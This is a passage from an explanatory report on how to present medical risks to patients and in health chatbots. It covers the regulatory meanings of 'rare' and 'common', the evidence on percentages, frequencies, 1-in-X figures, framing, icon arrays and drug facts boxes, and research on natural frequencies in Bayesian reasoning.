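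"Rare" has another official meaning when it describes a disease. As Vanderbilt Health explains in an article on how language models misread risk terms, the US National Institutes of Health counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at any one time, or fewer than about 1 in 1,650 people. That threshold falls within the European band for a "rare" side effect, but it refers to the share of a whole population living with a disease, not the share of a drug's users who develop a reaction. The disease definition also has no lower limit, so it includes conditions that affect one person in a million. A chatbot that explains a "rare side effect of a drug for a rare disease" therefore needs to give a separate figure for each use of "rare".

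### Does a number beside the word help?

Printing a number beside the word could prevent misunderstanding while keeping the familiar terms. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients* by asking 187 users of a cancer charity's website to imagine having to take tamoxifen. Each person read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of its side effects, which used words such as "common", frequencies such as "less than 1 in 10 people", or both.

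People who saw only the frequencies estimated the chance of two of the four side effects more accurately than both other groups. They were also more accurate about the chance of getting any side effect, and rated the drug's risk to health as lower. Since the combined version contained the same kind of frequency, adding the word seems to have made people's estimates worse. There was no clear difference for the other two side effects, but with only about 60 people in each group, the study could have missed one.

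Knapp, Gardner and Woolf later tested the EMA's recommended wording in a trial of 339 people, using side effects of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. Yang and colleagues report that combining words with numbers raised people's estimates for every side effect in the trial, and that the increase was statistically significant for four of them. Changing "may affect" to "will affect" made no material difference. In a University of York announcement, Knapp said this was "a single study, testing one medicine" and that participants were recruited online, but that no evidence supported the combined format.

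The effects on what people expect or decide are less certain. Smith and colleagues found two studies that compared combined wording with numbers alone and measured expectations of side effects. One had mixed results and the other showed no effect. Büchter and colleagues found signs that adding the word weakens the number's influence on people's decisions about taking a drug, but the evidence came from one study and an analysis they had not planned in advance.

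An experiment outside medicine seems at first to favour combining words with numbers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained terms such as "very unlikely". American intelligence agencies have official ranges for these terms, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely". One group saw the range in brackets after the term, another could click to open a table of ranges, and a third could see the range by hovering over the term. A control group saw only the words.

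Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant, and the researchers measured how much this range overlapped with the official one. Someone who answered 1% to 15% for "very unlikely" scored 53%, because that answer shared 10 percentage points with the official range and the two ranges together covered 19. The average score was 66% with the range in brackets and 32% with words alone. The table and the mouse-over text helped much less. In an earlier study of climate reports that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened a linked table only about one time in eight. If a chatbot puts its definition of "rare" behind a link, most patients will probably never see it.

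These results are compatible with those of Knapp and colleagues because the studies made different comparisons. Wintle and colleagues showed that a word with a number is clearer than a word alone, but they did not test a number alone, which did better in the drug trials. The intelligence scale is also closer to ordinary usage. Few people would object to calling a 10% chance "very unlikely", whereas calling a 2.5% risk "common" contradicts what most readers mean by the word, so a number in brackets has to correct the word rather than make it more precise. Even with the range on the screen, people's answers in the intelligence experiment overlapped with it by only two-thirds on average.

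A specific number may also be better than a band. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues review, 134 people read about tamoxifen. Those given absolute frequencies instead of bands were more accurate about two of four side effects and about the overall risk.

### Should regulators keep the bands?

The best argument for the bands is that they give every leaflet the same structure, so a patient with four prescriptions can compare them, at least roughly. *Changes in side effect risk communication in patient information leaflets* compared leaflets for frequently dispensed medicines in 2006 and 2012, and found the later ones much more likely to give frequencies and to do so consistently. However, Yang and colleagues cite an audit of 100 leaflets in which only 66% used the EMA's format.

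Bands also suit sparse data because they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. If 2 out of 3,000 people in trials had a reaction, one more case would change the estimate from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 1,000. Bands also break up a list of perhaps forty side effects into manageable groups, with the most frequent first.

These are good reasons to group side effects by frequency, but the groups don't need labels like "common" and "rare". A leaflet could use "up to 1 in 10 people" and "up to 1 in 100 people" as headings, which would keep the shared structure, the order and the wide ranges while removing only the words, the part readers misinterpret most. Trials provide reasonably precise figures for frequent side effects, so even a numerical band discards useful information about them.

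Doctors who know the definitions can use the words as shorthand, but a patient who sees "common" doesn't know that it is a technical term and so has no reason to look up its definition. The case for removing the words from leaflets is stronger than the case for keeping them, although the evidence comes mostly from people who were imagining that they had to take a drug.

The EMA's draft recommends its frequency convention but doesn't require it, and companies can use other descriptions if user testing supports them. But the draft also calls for both words and numbers as far as possible, so a company that wanted to drop the words would have to justify doing so.

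### Do the conventions bind a chatbot?

The Commission and the EMA wrote their guideline and template for companies that hold or apply for permission to sell a medicine. Neither document sets rules for how a doctor, a journalist or a chatbot should describe a risk, so neither obliges a chatbot to use these bands. The draft of version 11 also covers only the documents that companies supply with their medicines. The FDA's advice on presenting numbers likewise applies to drug companies' promotional material.

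A drug company's own chatbot may be a partial exception. Under the EMA's draft, any other information source that a leaflet directs patients to must be compatible with the summary for doctors and not promotional. A chatbot linked from the leaflet would presumably have to meet both requirements. It could do so without using the word "common", by giving the figure that 2.5% of trial participants had constipation.

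Other laws, such as those on medical devices, AI and consumer protection, may apply to a chatbot's medical answers, depending on the country and on what its maker sells it for. They could conceivably make a company liable for using "rare" in a badly misleading way. But a general duty to avoid misleading patients is different from a duty to follow the European scale, and the two would sometimes conflict, because an answer that uses "common" exactly as regulators define it can still mislead most of its readers.

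Developers can therefore have a chatbot give the figure and leave out the word. It still needs the regulators' definitions, because patients will ask about words they have read in a leaflet. If someone asks what "rare" means there, the chatbot should explain that the company put the risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

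## Which numerical formats do people understand best?

A chatbot that gives a figure instead of the word "common" can write it in several ways. If a drug causes constipation in 2.5% of users, the chatbot can give the risk as a percentage (2.5%), as a simple frequency (25 in 1,000) or in the 1-in-X format (1 in 40), where the first number is always one and the second changes with the risk. All three are correct, but people remember, compare and react to them differently.

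### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

The most detailed evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, an American project that reviewed research on communicating health numbers. The team looked for studies published up to 2020 that gave patients or other lay people the same information in at least two formats and compared the results. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports 1,119 findings from 316 papers on probabilities.

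Each finding concerns one comparison of formats, one outcome and one kind of task. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that presents the risks of several treatments as percentages, bar charts or icon arrays. An icon array is a grid of figures, some marked to show how many people are affected. If the study measures what people remember, whether they can spot the best treatment and which one they choose, it produces nine findings, because there are three pairs of formats and three outcomes.

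The team separated studies in which people read one probability, such as the chance of a side effect, from those in which they judged the difference between two, such as the risk with and without a drug. It also separated several abilities that researchers often group together as "understanding". Someone may find a number on the page but not remember it later, or remember two numbers but be unable to subtract them.

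Two experts rated the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, and the team set aside those that scored 4 or less. It called evidence "strong" if there were at least two findings, at least one of them was highly credible, and nearly all of them agreed. "Weak" evidence was often a single good study that nobody had repeated. The team called evidence "insufficient" if findings contradicted each other or if the only finding was moderately credible.

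These grades describe how sure the team was of a finding, not how much a format matters. The team counted statistically significant results instead of averaging effect sizes, so evidence for a small effect can be graded strong. Evidence that two formats do not differ can also be graded strong, but it is less convincing when the studies were small.

### Reading a single risk

For a single risk, the evidence doesn't show that frequencies are easier to understand than percentages, despite their reputation. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found conflicting results on how well people identify or remember the number. In a large trial by Woloshin and Schwartz, people were better at finding figures in a table of drug effects when it gave percentages than when it gave frequencies or both. Sinayev and colleagues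 also found an advantage for percentages, Ruiz and colleagues found a slight advantage for frequencies, and Henneman and colleagues found no difference. Results were just as mixed in studies that asked people to do calculations with a single risk.

The choice between percentages and frequencies doesn't seem to affect how large a risk appears either. In the second part of their review, Ancker and colleagues describe five findings that showed no significant difference between the two. A sixth showed a difference, but that study put the percentages in a table and the frequencies in text, so the layout may have been responsible.

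Frequencies may owe their reputation partly to being usually given with a reference class, the group of people they refer to. The psychiatrist who prescribed fluoxetine, for example, changed the format and added the reference class at the same time. A percentage can also be given with a reference class, and Trevena and colleagues consider "10% of those with pre-diabetes" as acceptable as "10 in 100 people".

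A better reason to choose between a percentage and a frequency is to avoid decimals. In a large study by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered a percentage best when it was a whole number, and their recall fell with each added decimal place, up to three. Ancker and colleagues also report that extra digits made a risk seem larger, although the effect did not grow steadily with each digit. They grade the evidence on both points as weak because each rests on one study, but rounding 9.966% to 10% loses no useful information. Rounding 0.04% to a whole number would give 0%, so a chatbot can write it as 4 in 10,000 instead.

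Ancker and colleagues also describe three findings that favour exact frequencies over the "up to 1 in 10" wording in European leaflets.

The main drawback of the 1-in-X format is that it makes risks seem larger. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues examined, people judged a risk to be higher, or worried about it more, when it was in this format. The team calls this evidence strong, although Sirota and colleagues found the effect in only some of their own experiments, and another group found it only at certain levels of risk.

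These studies measured impressions, so they don't show whether "1 in 40" or "25 in 1,000" gives people the more accurate one. The concern is that a patient might refuse a drug when its risk is written one way and accept it when the same risk is written the other way. Pighin (2023) reports evidence that the format can change real choices, though about money rather than health. In four online studies, 1,039 people received £1 and chose between losing part of it for certain and taking a gamble that could lose it all. When the two options were worth the same on average, people were less willing to gamble if the chance of losing was in the 1-in-X format. The effect remained when the gamble was worth somewhat more, but disappeared when the gap widened. If medical choices work the same way, the format will matter most when a treatment's benefits and harms are closely balanced.

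### Comparing two risks

If one drug causes a rash in 1 in 25 users and another in 1 in 40, a hurried reader may see that 40 is larger than 25 and conclude that the second drug is riskier, even though it is safer. To find out how much safer, she would have to subtract 1/40 from 1/25. If the chatbot instead writes 40 in 1,000 and 25 in 1,000, the larger number is the larger risk, and the reader can easily see that the difference is 15 in 1,000.

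The evidence that matching denominators help people pick out the larger risk is weaker than the example suggests. Ancker and colleagues identified two highly credible findings in favour of matching denominators and two that showed no difference. In one of the latter, by Cuite and colleagues, people even did better with 1-in-X than with percentages.

The evidence is much better for calculations. Four consistent findings showed that people were more accurate when comparing groups of the same size. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people calculated the difference between two risks more accurately from frequencies than from percentages or 1-in-X figures. Four of five findings supported this, and the fifth came from a small study. Frequencies therefore have an advantage when people compare risks, but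 not when they read a single one.

This advantage matters less if patients don't have to calculate anything. Benda and colleagues note that it is good practice to do the arithmetic for the reader. A printed leaflet can include only the calculations its writer foresaw, but a chatbot can calculate the difference in risk between any two drugs a patient asks about. It should still show both risks, so the patient can see where the difference comes from.

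The size of the denominator may matter too. In a small study, people remembered frequencies better with denominators of 100 or 1,000 than of 5,000 or 10,000, mostly because they forgot the larger denominators. People may also react to the first number in a frequency and neglect the second, so that 20 in 1,000 seems larger than 2 in 100. Two well-known experiments by Yamagishi support this theory, but Ancker and colleagues found that most other studies of denominators showed no effect on how large a risk seemed.

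A reasonable rule is to use the smallest round denominator that gives whole numbers for every risk in the answer. This is awkward when the risks are far apart. For example, side effects that occur in 30% and 0.04% of users would be written as "3,000 in 10,000" and "4 in 10,000", but this shows the difference more clearly than "3 in 10" and "4 in 10,000".

### Describing what a treatment does

Suppose 20 in 1,000 people with a certain condition have a stroke within five years, and a drug lowers this to 15 in 1,000. A chatbot could describe the benefit in any of these ways.

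| Format | Wording | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Two absolute risks | 20 in 1,000 have a stroke without the drug and 15 in 1,000 with it | none |
| Absolute reduction | 5 fewer strokes per 1,000 people | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Relative reduction | the drug cuts the risk of stroke by 25% | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| Number needed to treat | 200 people must take the drug for five years to prevent one stroke | 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 |

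If a drug lowered a risk from 4 to 3 in 10,000, the relative reduction would be 25%, but the number needed to treat would be 10,000.

People are more willing to accept a treatment when they read the relative reduction in risk than when they read the absolute reduction or a pair of risks. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in 14 of 17 findings, making it one of the best-supported results in the review. Two further findings showed that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective.

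Whether relative reductions are also harder to understand depends on the task. In a study by Sheridan and colleagues, people were better at picking the more effective of two treatments when they saw relative reductions than when they saw absolute reductions, numbers needed to treat or all three formats together. This task is fairly easy because people only have to compare two percentages, such as 50% and 25%, but the comparison is valid only if both treatments act on the same baseline risk. People were less accurate when they had to calculate the absolute benefit from a relative reduction. Benda and colleagues rate the evidence on both points as weak. For a patient deciding whether to take a drug at all, the absolute benefit is more useful than the relative reduction.

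An earlier Cochrane review, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl et al., 2011), reached similar conclusions. It covered 35 studies of health professionals and lay people, and averaged effect sizes instead of counting significant results. People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but relative reductions seemed larger and persuaded them more. They understood the number needed to treat less well than either.

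The number needed to treat can mislead people in the same way as the 1-in-X format, because a smaller number means a larger benefit. It also gives little information about what happens to everyone else. Of the 200 people in the example, one avoids a stroke because of the drug, three have a stroke despite taking it, and 196 would not have had a stroke even without it.

The two reviews differ somewhat on how persuasive this format is. Benda and colleagues conclude, based on six of seven findings, that it makes people less willing to accept a treatment than most other formats do. Akl and colleagues found little difference between it and the absolute reduction. These results may be compatible, because Benda and colleagues included comparisons with relative reductions, which are unusually persuasive.

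The way a report words the same absolute figures can also affect how much people worry. Suppose 10 in 100 people get headaches without a drug and 13 in 100 get them with it. In two findings, people worried less about side effects when they read the baseline risk and the number of extra cases ("10 in 100, plus 3 more") than when they read the two totals. Their lower worry seems justified, since 10 of the 13 would get headaches without the drug.

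Some heart-risk calculators avoid probabilities and tell people they have, for instance, the heart of a 60-year-old. In one study, people remembered this "heart age" better than percentages after two weeks, but trusted it less. It also made them less willing to act than relative risk reductions did. Ancker and colleagues note that heart age has no single accepted method of calculation, so two chatbots could give the same patient different ages.

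### Gains, losses and other people's stories

A chatbot can write that 15 in 1,000 people have a stroke (a loss frame) or that 985 in 1,000 do not (a gain frame). Ancker and colleagues reported 11 findings on success, and in all of them success seemed more likely when people read the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. For harms, only four of eight findings showed that a harm seemed more likely when people read the chance of having it rather than the chance of avoiding it. The other four showed no effect.

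Framing also influences decisions. People are more likely to choose a treatment described as reducing the chance of death from 10% to 5% than the same treatment described as raising the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. This is probably because halving a risk sounds impressive, while 95 is only about 6% more than 90 in relative terms. Benda and colleagues call the evidence for this framing effect strong, but they base this on three findings, one of which showed no effect.

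The effect is different when people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a classic problem, one programme will save 200 of 600 people for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. People are more likely to take the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. A patient choosing between risky surgery and a safer drug may react the same way.

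One precaution is to give both numbers, as in "15 have a stroke and 985 do not". In a study by Perneger and Agoritsas, people were better at picking the more effective treatment when they read about deaths, or about both deaths and survivors, than when they read about survivors alone. Showing both groups may make charts slightly harder to read accurately. In one experiment by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, people read charts that highlighted only survivors more accurately than charts that highlighted both groups, but a second experiment did not confirm this.

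The order of benefits and harms may matter as well. In a study by Ubel and colleagues, people who read about the benefits first were better at telling which harm was more likely, but were also more worried about side effects. When the researchers added the risks of other cancers for comparison, the order no longer made a difference. This is one study, so it doesn't justify a firm rule.

Stories about individual patients influence people more than the evidence in them justifies. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding stories about people who benefited from a treatment makes readers more likely to choose it. In one of the studies, stories made people less likely to choose the treatment with the best chance of success. Telling people what most others like them have chosen also influences their choice. A chatbot that adds "many patients find this drug life-changing" to a careful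 set of numbers may therefore make those numbers less helpful.

### Icon arrays, and what a text-only chat can do instead

An icon array can show everyone or only the people who have the outcome. For a risk of 4 in 100, a full array has 4 coloured figures and 96 white ones, while a partial array has only the 4 coloured figures. Ancker and colleagues found that partial graphics make risks seem larger. Benda and colleagues found that they also make treatments seem more effective and make people more willing to pay for or accept those treatments.

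Full arrays have less effect than their popularity suggests. The team found strong evidence that adding one to a frequency doesn't change how large the risk seems. It also rated as strong the evidence that a risk seems smaller in a full array than as a number alone, but that rating looks generous because nearly as many findings showed no difference. Studies disagree about whether adding an array helps people remember a risk, though arrays of human figures are more memorable than arrays of blocks.

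Graphics help most when people have to work out the difference between two risks. Benda and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but all three findings came from the same research group, and the benefit may be limited to people who are good at reading graphs. Grouping the coloured figures in a grid together, instead of scattering them, helps people choose the largest of several risks.

A chatbot that can only write text can still copy the most important feature of a full array by giving the numbers for both groups: "Of 1,000 people who take the drug, 15 have a stroke and 985 do not." It could also type a grid of symbols, but to show a risk of 4 in 100 it would have to type all 100, because a row of four emoji would be a partial graphic. In a grid of 100, the drop from 20 to 15 in 1,000 would be only half a symbol. A long grid may also break up on a phone, and screen readers may read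 every symbol aloud to blind users.

The closest evidence on typed grids is an experiment by Weinstein and colleagues that used sheets of typed dots. Showing the risk as dots instead of a number did not change how large it seemed, and neither did adding dots for unaffected people. A sentence that mentions both affected and unaffected people is shorter than a grid and probably works as well.

Making the graphic move does not seem to help. In a study by Fraenkel and colleagues, people remembered risks better from a still icon array with numbers than from an animated slide show or a spinner they could turn themselves. Another study found that animated arrays did not help people identify the larger risk, and that some kinds of animation made it harder. Okan and colleagues did find that people calculated more accurately with animated arrays, but they had also added questions that prompted people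 to think about the graph, and those questions may have caused the improvement. If so, a chatbot could ask such questions without animation. Ancker and colleagues conclude that researchers have not studied animation and interactivity well, even though both are common online.

### Tables and drug facts boxes

A chatbot describing several benefits and harms can put them in a table. A drug facts box is a standard table that lists how many people have each outcome with and without the drug. The box for the stroke drug might look like the following, with invented side effects.

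| Out of 1,000 people over five years | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 20 | 15 |
| Muscle pain | 50 | 60 |
| Serious bleeding | 3 | 5 |

This table gives the baseline risks, the period and a common denominator. A patient can see that 1,000 people would have 5 fewer strokes but 10 more cases of muscle pain and 2 more of serious bleeding. Giving the same information in sentences would take at least a paragraph.

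The evidence that people understand tables better than text is weak. Brick and colleagues found that a facts box helped people identify risks and calculate differences, but people remembered very little after a month, whether they had read the box or text. Tait and colleagues found an advantage for tables in one study and none in a similar one. Tables may be more useful in a chat than these results suggest, because patients can look back at the numbers instead of having to remember them.

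It is also unclear whether the numbers in the box should be frequencies or percentages. In the trial by Woloshin and Schwartz, people did better with percentages, both at finding individual risks and at answering questions about the differences between them. But in this example some percentages would have decimals, such as 1.5% and 0.3%, which people seem to remember less well. Explaining how to read the table does not clearly help. In a study by Mühlbauer and colleagues, instructions made people better at finding the difference between two risks but worse at finding the individual numbers.

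### How well the 2021 decision-aid standards hold up

Much of the usual advice on presenting risks comes from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, founded in 2003 to improve decision aids. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, introduce its latest update, a set of 13 articles on 11 topics. Two of these articles, including one by Bonner and colleagues, make 35 recommendations about probabilities. The articles reviewed selected topics and did not search for every relevant study, so the later project is a useful check on them.

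Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared the 35 recommendations from 2021 with the project's findings and found no evidence against any of them. The findings strongly supported avoiding verbal probability terms, 1-in-X figures and relative risks, showing the whole group in graphics, and using the same denominator throughout. The comparison was not fully independent, because Zikmund-Fisher had helped write the recommendations.

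Most of this strong evidence shows that some formats make a risk or benefit seem larger, or change what people intend to do. The exception is the evidence that matching denominators help people calculate correctly. A developer who follows all the well-supported advice can therefore be fairly confident that a chatbot won't exaggerate risks or benefits, but less confident that patients will remember the numbers or know what to do with them. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose, and that writers must first decide what they want the format to achieve.

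Developers don't always follow even the simple recommendations. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* rated five aids on whether patients could compare their options over the same period, and two received the lowest mark. One also received the lowest mark on whether it used the same denominator.

The evidence is weaker for comparing a patient's risk with the average. Telling a patient with a 7% risk that the average is 5% may help her recognise that hers is above average. But of 15 findings on whether such comparisons affect people's impressions of their own risk, about half showed an effect. A patient might also conclude that a below-average risk needs no attention, even if it is high enough to treat.

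The evidence for labels such as "normal" and "abnormal" is also weak. They may help people classify a result, but Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which the labels also amplified people's reactions to it. In another study, adding the probability to a test result labeled "abnormal" did not change how people classified it. If a chatbot introduces a number with "your risk is low", the patient may remember only the label.

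The later project did not settle how to convey uncertainty either. In one highly credible study, people who saw a single figure answered questions about a risk more accurately than people who saw a range. However, those who saw the range had to report its highest value, which is a harder task, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot should hide the range.

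## When do natural frequencies help?

A patient whose screening test comes back positive wants to know how likely she is to have the disease. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive test who have the disease. It depends on three numbers. The prevalence, which psychologists call the base rate, is the share of the whole group that has the disease. The sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease who test positive.

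Doctors and patients often make mistakes when they combine a disease's prevalence with a test's accuracy, if both are given as percentages. They do better, though still not well, with natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one group, split first by whether they have the disease and then by their test result.

### One screening test, worked twice

Suppose 1% of a group have a disease, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%. Bayes' rule, a formula named after the 18th-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. It divides the probability of having the disease and testing positive by the probability of testing positive for any reason:

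(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

Natural frequencies express risk as counts of people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and 9 of them, or about 9%, have the disease.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 9 | 1 | 10 |
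| Do not have it | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The percentages 90% and 9% refer to groups of very different sizes, so applying Bayes' rule means multiplying each by the size of its group before adding them. With counts, the multiplication is already done, since 9 is 90% of 10 people and 89 is about 9% of 990. Only an addition and a division remain. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) made this comparison in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* and pointed out that a reader who has the counts doesn't need to consider the prevalence separately.

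Natural frequencies also keep the prevalence visible. The table shows that most positive results are false alarms because 990 of the 1,000 people are healthy. If the prevalence were 10%, 90 of the 100 people with the disease would test positive, along with 81 of the other 900, so the positive predictive value would be 90 in 171, or 53%. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes a 1986 survey in which only 13 of 50 German doctors realised that a higher prevalence means a higher positive predictive value.

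### Why "3 in 100" is not a natural frequency

Counts can mislead readers when they leave out the prevalence of the disease. For example, a writer could truthfully state in a leaflet that 900 in 1,000 people with the disease test positive, as do 90 in 1,000 people without it. Because the writer has made the two groups equal in size, these counts don't reflect the prevalence. A reader who adds them up will conclude that 900 of 990 people with a positive test, or 91%, have the disease. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, exclude such counts from their definition of natural frequencies. They switched to this term from "frequency format" because others kept taking the old term to mean frequencies of any kind.

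The newer term, "natural frequencies", has also been used inconsistently. In a 2011 Cochrane review, Akl and colleagues concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. The same year, Woloshin and Schwartz concluded from their trial of drug tables that natural frequencies "are not the best format" for a treatment's benefits and harms. Gigerenzer (2011) attributed the contradiction to differing definitions rather than the data. The drug tables contained simple frequencies, while the research on natural frequencies was about test results.

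The confusion persists in *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026), which calls "18 out of 100 women like you will fracture in the next 10 years" a natural frequency. The paper cites research on physicians who calculated positive predictive values as evidence that people understand such statements better than percentages, but a woman reading about her fracture risk doesn't have to calculate anything.

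The same applies to side effects. "3 in 100 people get a rash" involves no second group and no test result, so using a count doesn't save the reader any multiplication. This may be why studies comparing percentages with simple frequencies for a single risk have found neither format consistently better. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that people in gambling experiments who had read a probability reported it at least as accurately in percentages as in frequencies. A developer who wants a chatbot to write "3 in 100" therefore needs a reason other than the research on natural frequencies.

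### What the first experiments found

Before 1995, researchers had mostly tested people with percentages, and people did poorly. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a 1978 study in which 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School estimated the positive predictive value of a test with a 5% false-positive rate, for a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. The most common answer was 95%, given by 27 people. Only 11 gave 2%, which is correct if the test detects every case.

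For their 1995 paper, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems when they read the prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate as percentages, and 46% when they read them as natural frequencies.

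Another version of each problem reduced the arithmetic by giving only two numbers, the share of people who test positive and the share who both test positive and have the disease. The students solved 28% of these problems when the numbers were percentages and 50% when they were counts. Simpler arithmetic therefore seems to explain part of the benefit but not all of it. Two critics, Lewis and Keren, had argued that natural frequencies help because they describe the disease and the test result jointly. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the two-number percentage version also did this, yet students still did much worse with it than with counts.

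One explanation for part of the benefit of natural frequencies is evolutionary. Humans and other animals have always learned from experience by tallying cases, while percentages came into common use only in the 19th century. The experiments fit this theory but do not establish it, since whole numbers may just be more familiar or easier to keep in mind. Developers can have a chatbot use counts whichever explanation is right.

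In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 students percentages that named a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer". The students reached 60 correct solutions with these percentages, compared with 66 with probabilities about a single person. Naming the reference class clears up many misunderstandings of a single risk, but it does not help people combine three percentages.

### Physicians and medical students

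Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also tested 48 German physicians, who had been in practice for 14 years on average. Each worked on four problems about real tests, two stated in percentages and two in natural frequencies. An answer up to 5 percentage points off still counted as correct if the physician's notes showed valid reasoning. Physicians solved 10% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with natural frequencies. Advanced medical students did slightly better on the same problems, solving 18% and 57%.

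One physician, a 59-year-old clinic director, estimated the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 90% by adding the sensitivity (80%) to the false-positive rate (10%). Given a bowel cancer problem stated in counts, he remarked, "But that's so easy", and solved it.

The format also affected the kinds of mistakes people made. With percentages, physicians often gave the sensitivity as the answer, or subtracted the false-positive rate from it. In the screening example above, these mistakes would give 90% or 81%. With counts, the most common mistake was to give the prevalence, which would be 1%. Wrong answers were off by an average of 29 percentage points with counts and 51 with percentages. But a patient who thinks her risk is 1% when it is 9% may not go for the follow-up test.

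Later studies found lower success rates. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that in McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis, an average of 24% of people solved problems in natural frequencies and 4% solved them in percentages. People were therefore six times as likely to succeed with natural frequencies, but this amounts to only 20 more people in every 100. An earlier version of the analysis, presented at a conference as *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covered 90 comparisons from 30 papers. The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both formats came with pictures, and when the problem gave two numbers instead of three.

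### Natural frequencies against odds

A more recent trial by Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared natural frequencies with likelihood ratios. It recruited 167 medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz. Each student worked on a problem about a virus test in both formats, in random order.

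In the natural-frequency version, 10 of 1,000 people had the virus. The test was positive for 8 of these 10 and for 95 of the other 990, so the correct answer was 8 in 103. The other version used odds, which compare the number of people with the virus to the number without it, here 10 to 990. It also gave the test's likelihood ratio, about 8, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 80 to 990 after a positive result.

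Of the 329 students, 36.2% found the correct answer with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. Many who failed with odds seem to have been unfamiliar with them. Of 126 wrong answers, 43 had the correct first number but the wrong second one, such as 920 instead of 990. Students also rated natural frequencies much easier to understand.

Among the psychology students alone, the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.45, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 2.63). The data are compatible with a clear advantage for natural frequencies, no difference or a slight disadvantage. The advantage was also smaller among students who had never seen such problems before, and most patients probably haven't either. The trial did not include percentages, so it is not evidence for or against using counts instead of percentages.

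The result reversed when Schulz and colleagues asked about people who test positive twice: 4.9% of students answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 10.6% with odds. With odds, students multiply by 8 again, which gives 640 to 990. With natural frequencies, they have to turn "8 out of 10" and "95 out of 990" back into percentages and apply them to the 8 and 95 people who tested positive the first time. This brings back the step that natural frequencies were supposed to remove. Of the 119 students who had solved the first problem with natural frequencies, only 12 also solved the second.

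A chatbot can avoid this difficulty by doing the second count itself. In the earlier example, if everyone with a positive result took the test again, about 8 of the 9 people with the disease would test positive a second time, and so would about 8 of the 89 without it. Someone with two positive results would have about a 50% chance of having the disease. This assumes the errors in the two tests are independent, which is often false, since whatever caused an error in the first test may cause the same error in the second.

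### Why most people still fail

Weber and colleagues investigated why three-quarters of people fail even with natural frequencies. They asked 180 students in Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, to solve two problems and write down every step. Of the students given a problem in counts, 49% converted the counts into percentages, while only 18% of those given percentages converted them into counts.

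Students who converted the counts usually got the wrong answer. In a problem about heroin addiction, 61% of students who received counts and kept them found the correct answer, compared with 9% of those who converted them. Some of this gap may reflect ability rather than method, because the students chose how to calculate. Weber and colleagues attribute the conversion to habit. German schools teach students to solve such problems with percentages, and people tend to stick to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available.

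The benefit also varies from problem to problem. In the same study, students solved a problem about drunk driving only slightly more often when given counts (22%) than when given percentages (19%).

Natural frequencies may be least helpful to people with low numeracy, who most need help. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) studied 342 college students and found that the benefit went mainly to those with high numeracy. More encouragingly, six physicians in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's study said they were bad with numbers but did as well as their colleagues when given natural frequencies. But six people are very few, and a physician who feels bad at mathematics may still be more numerate than most patients.

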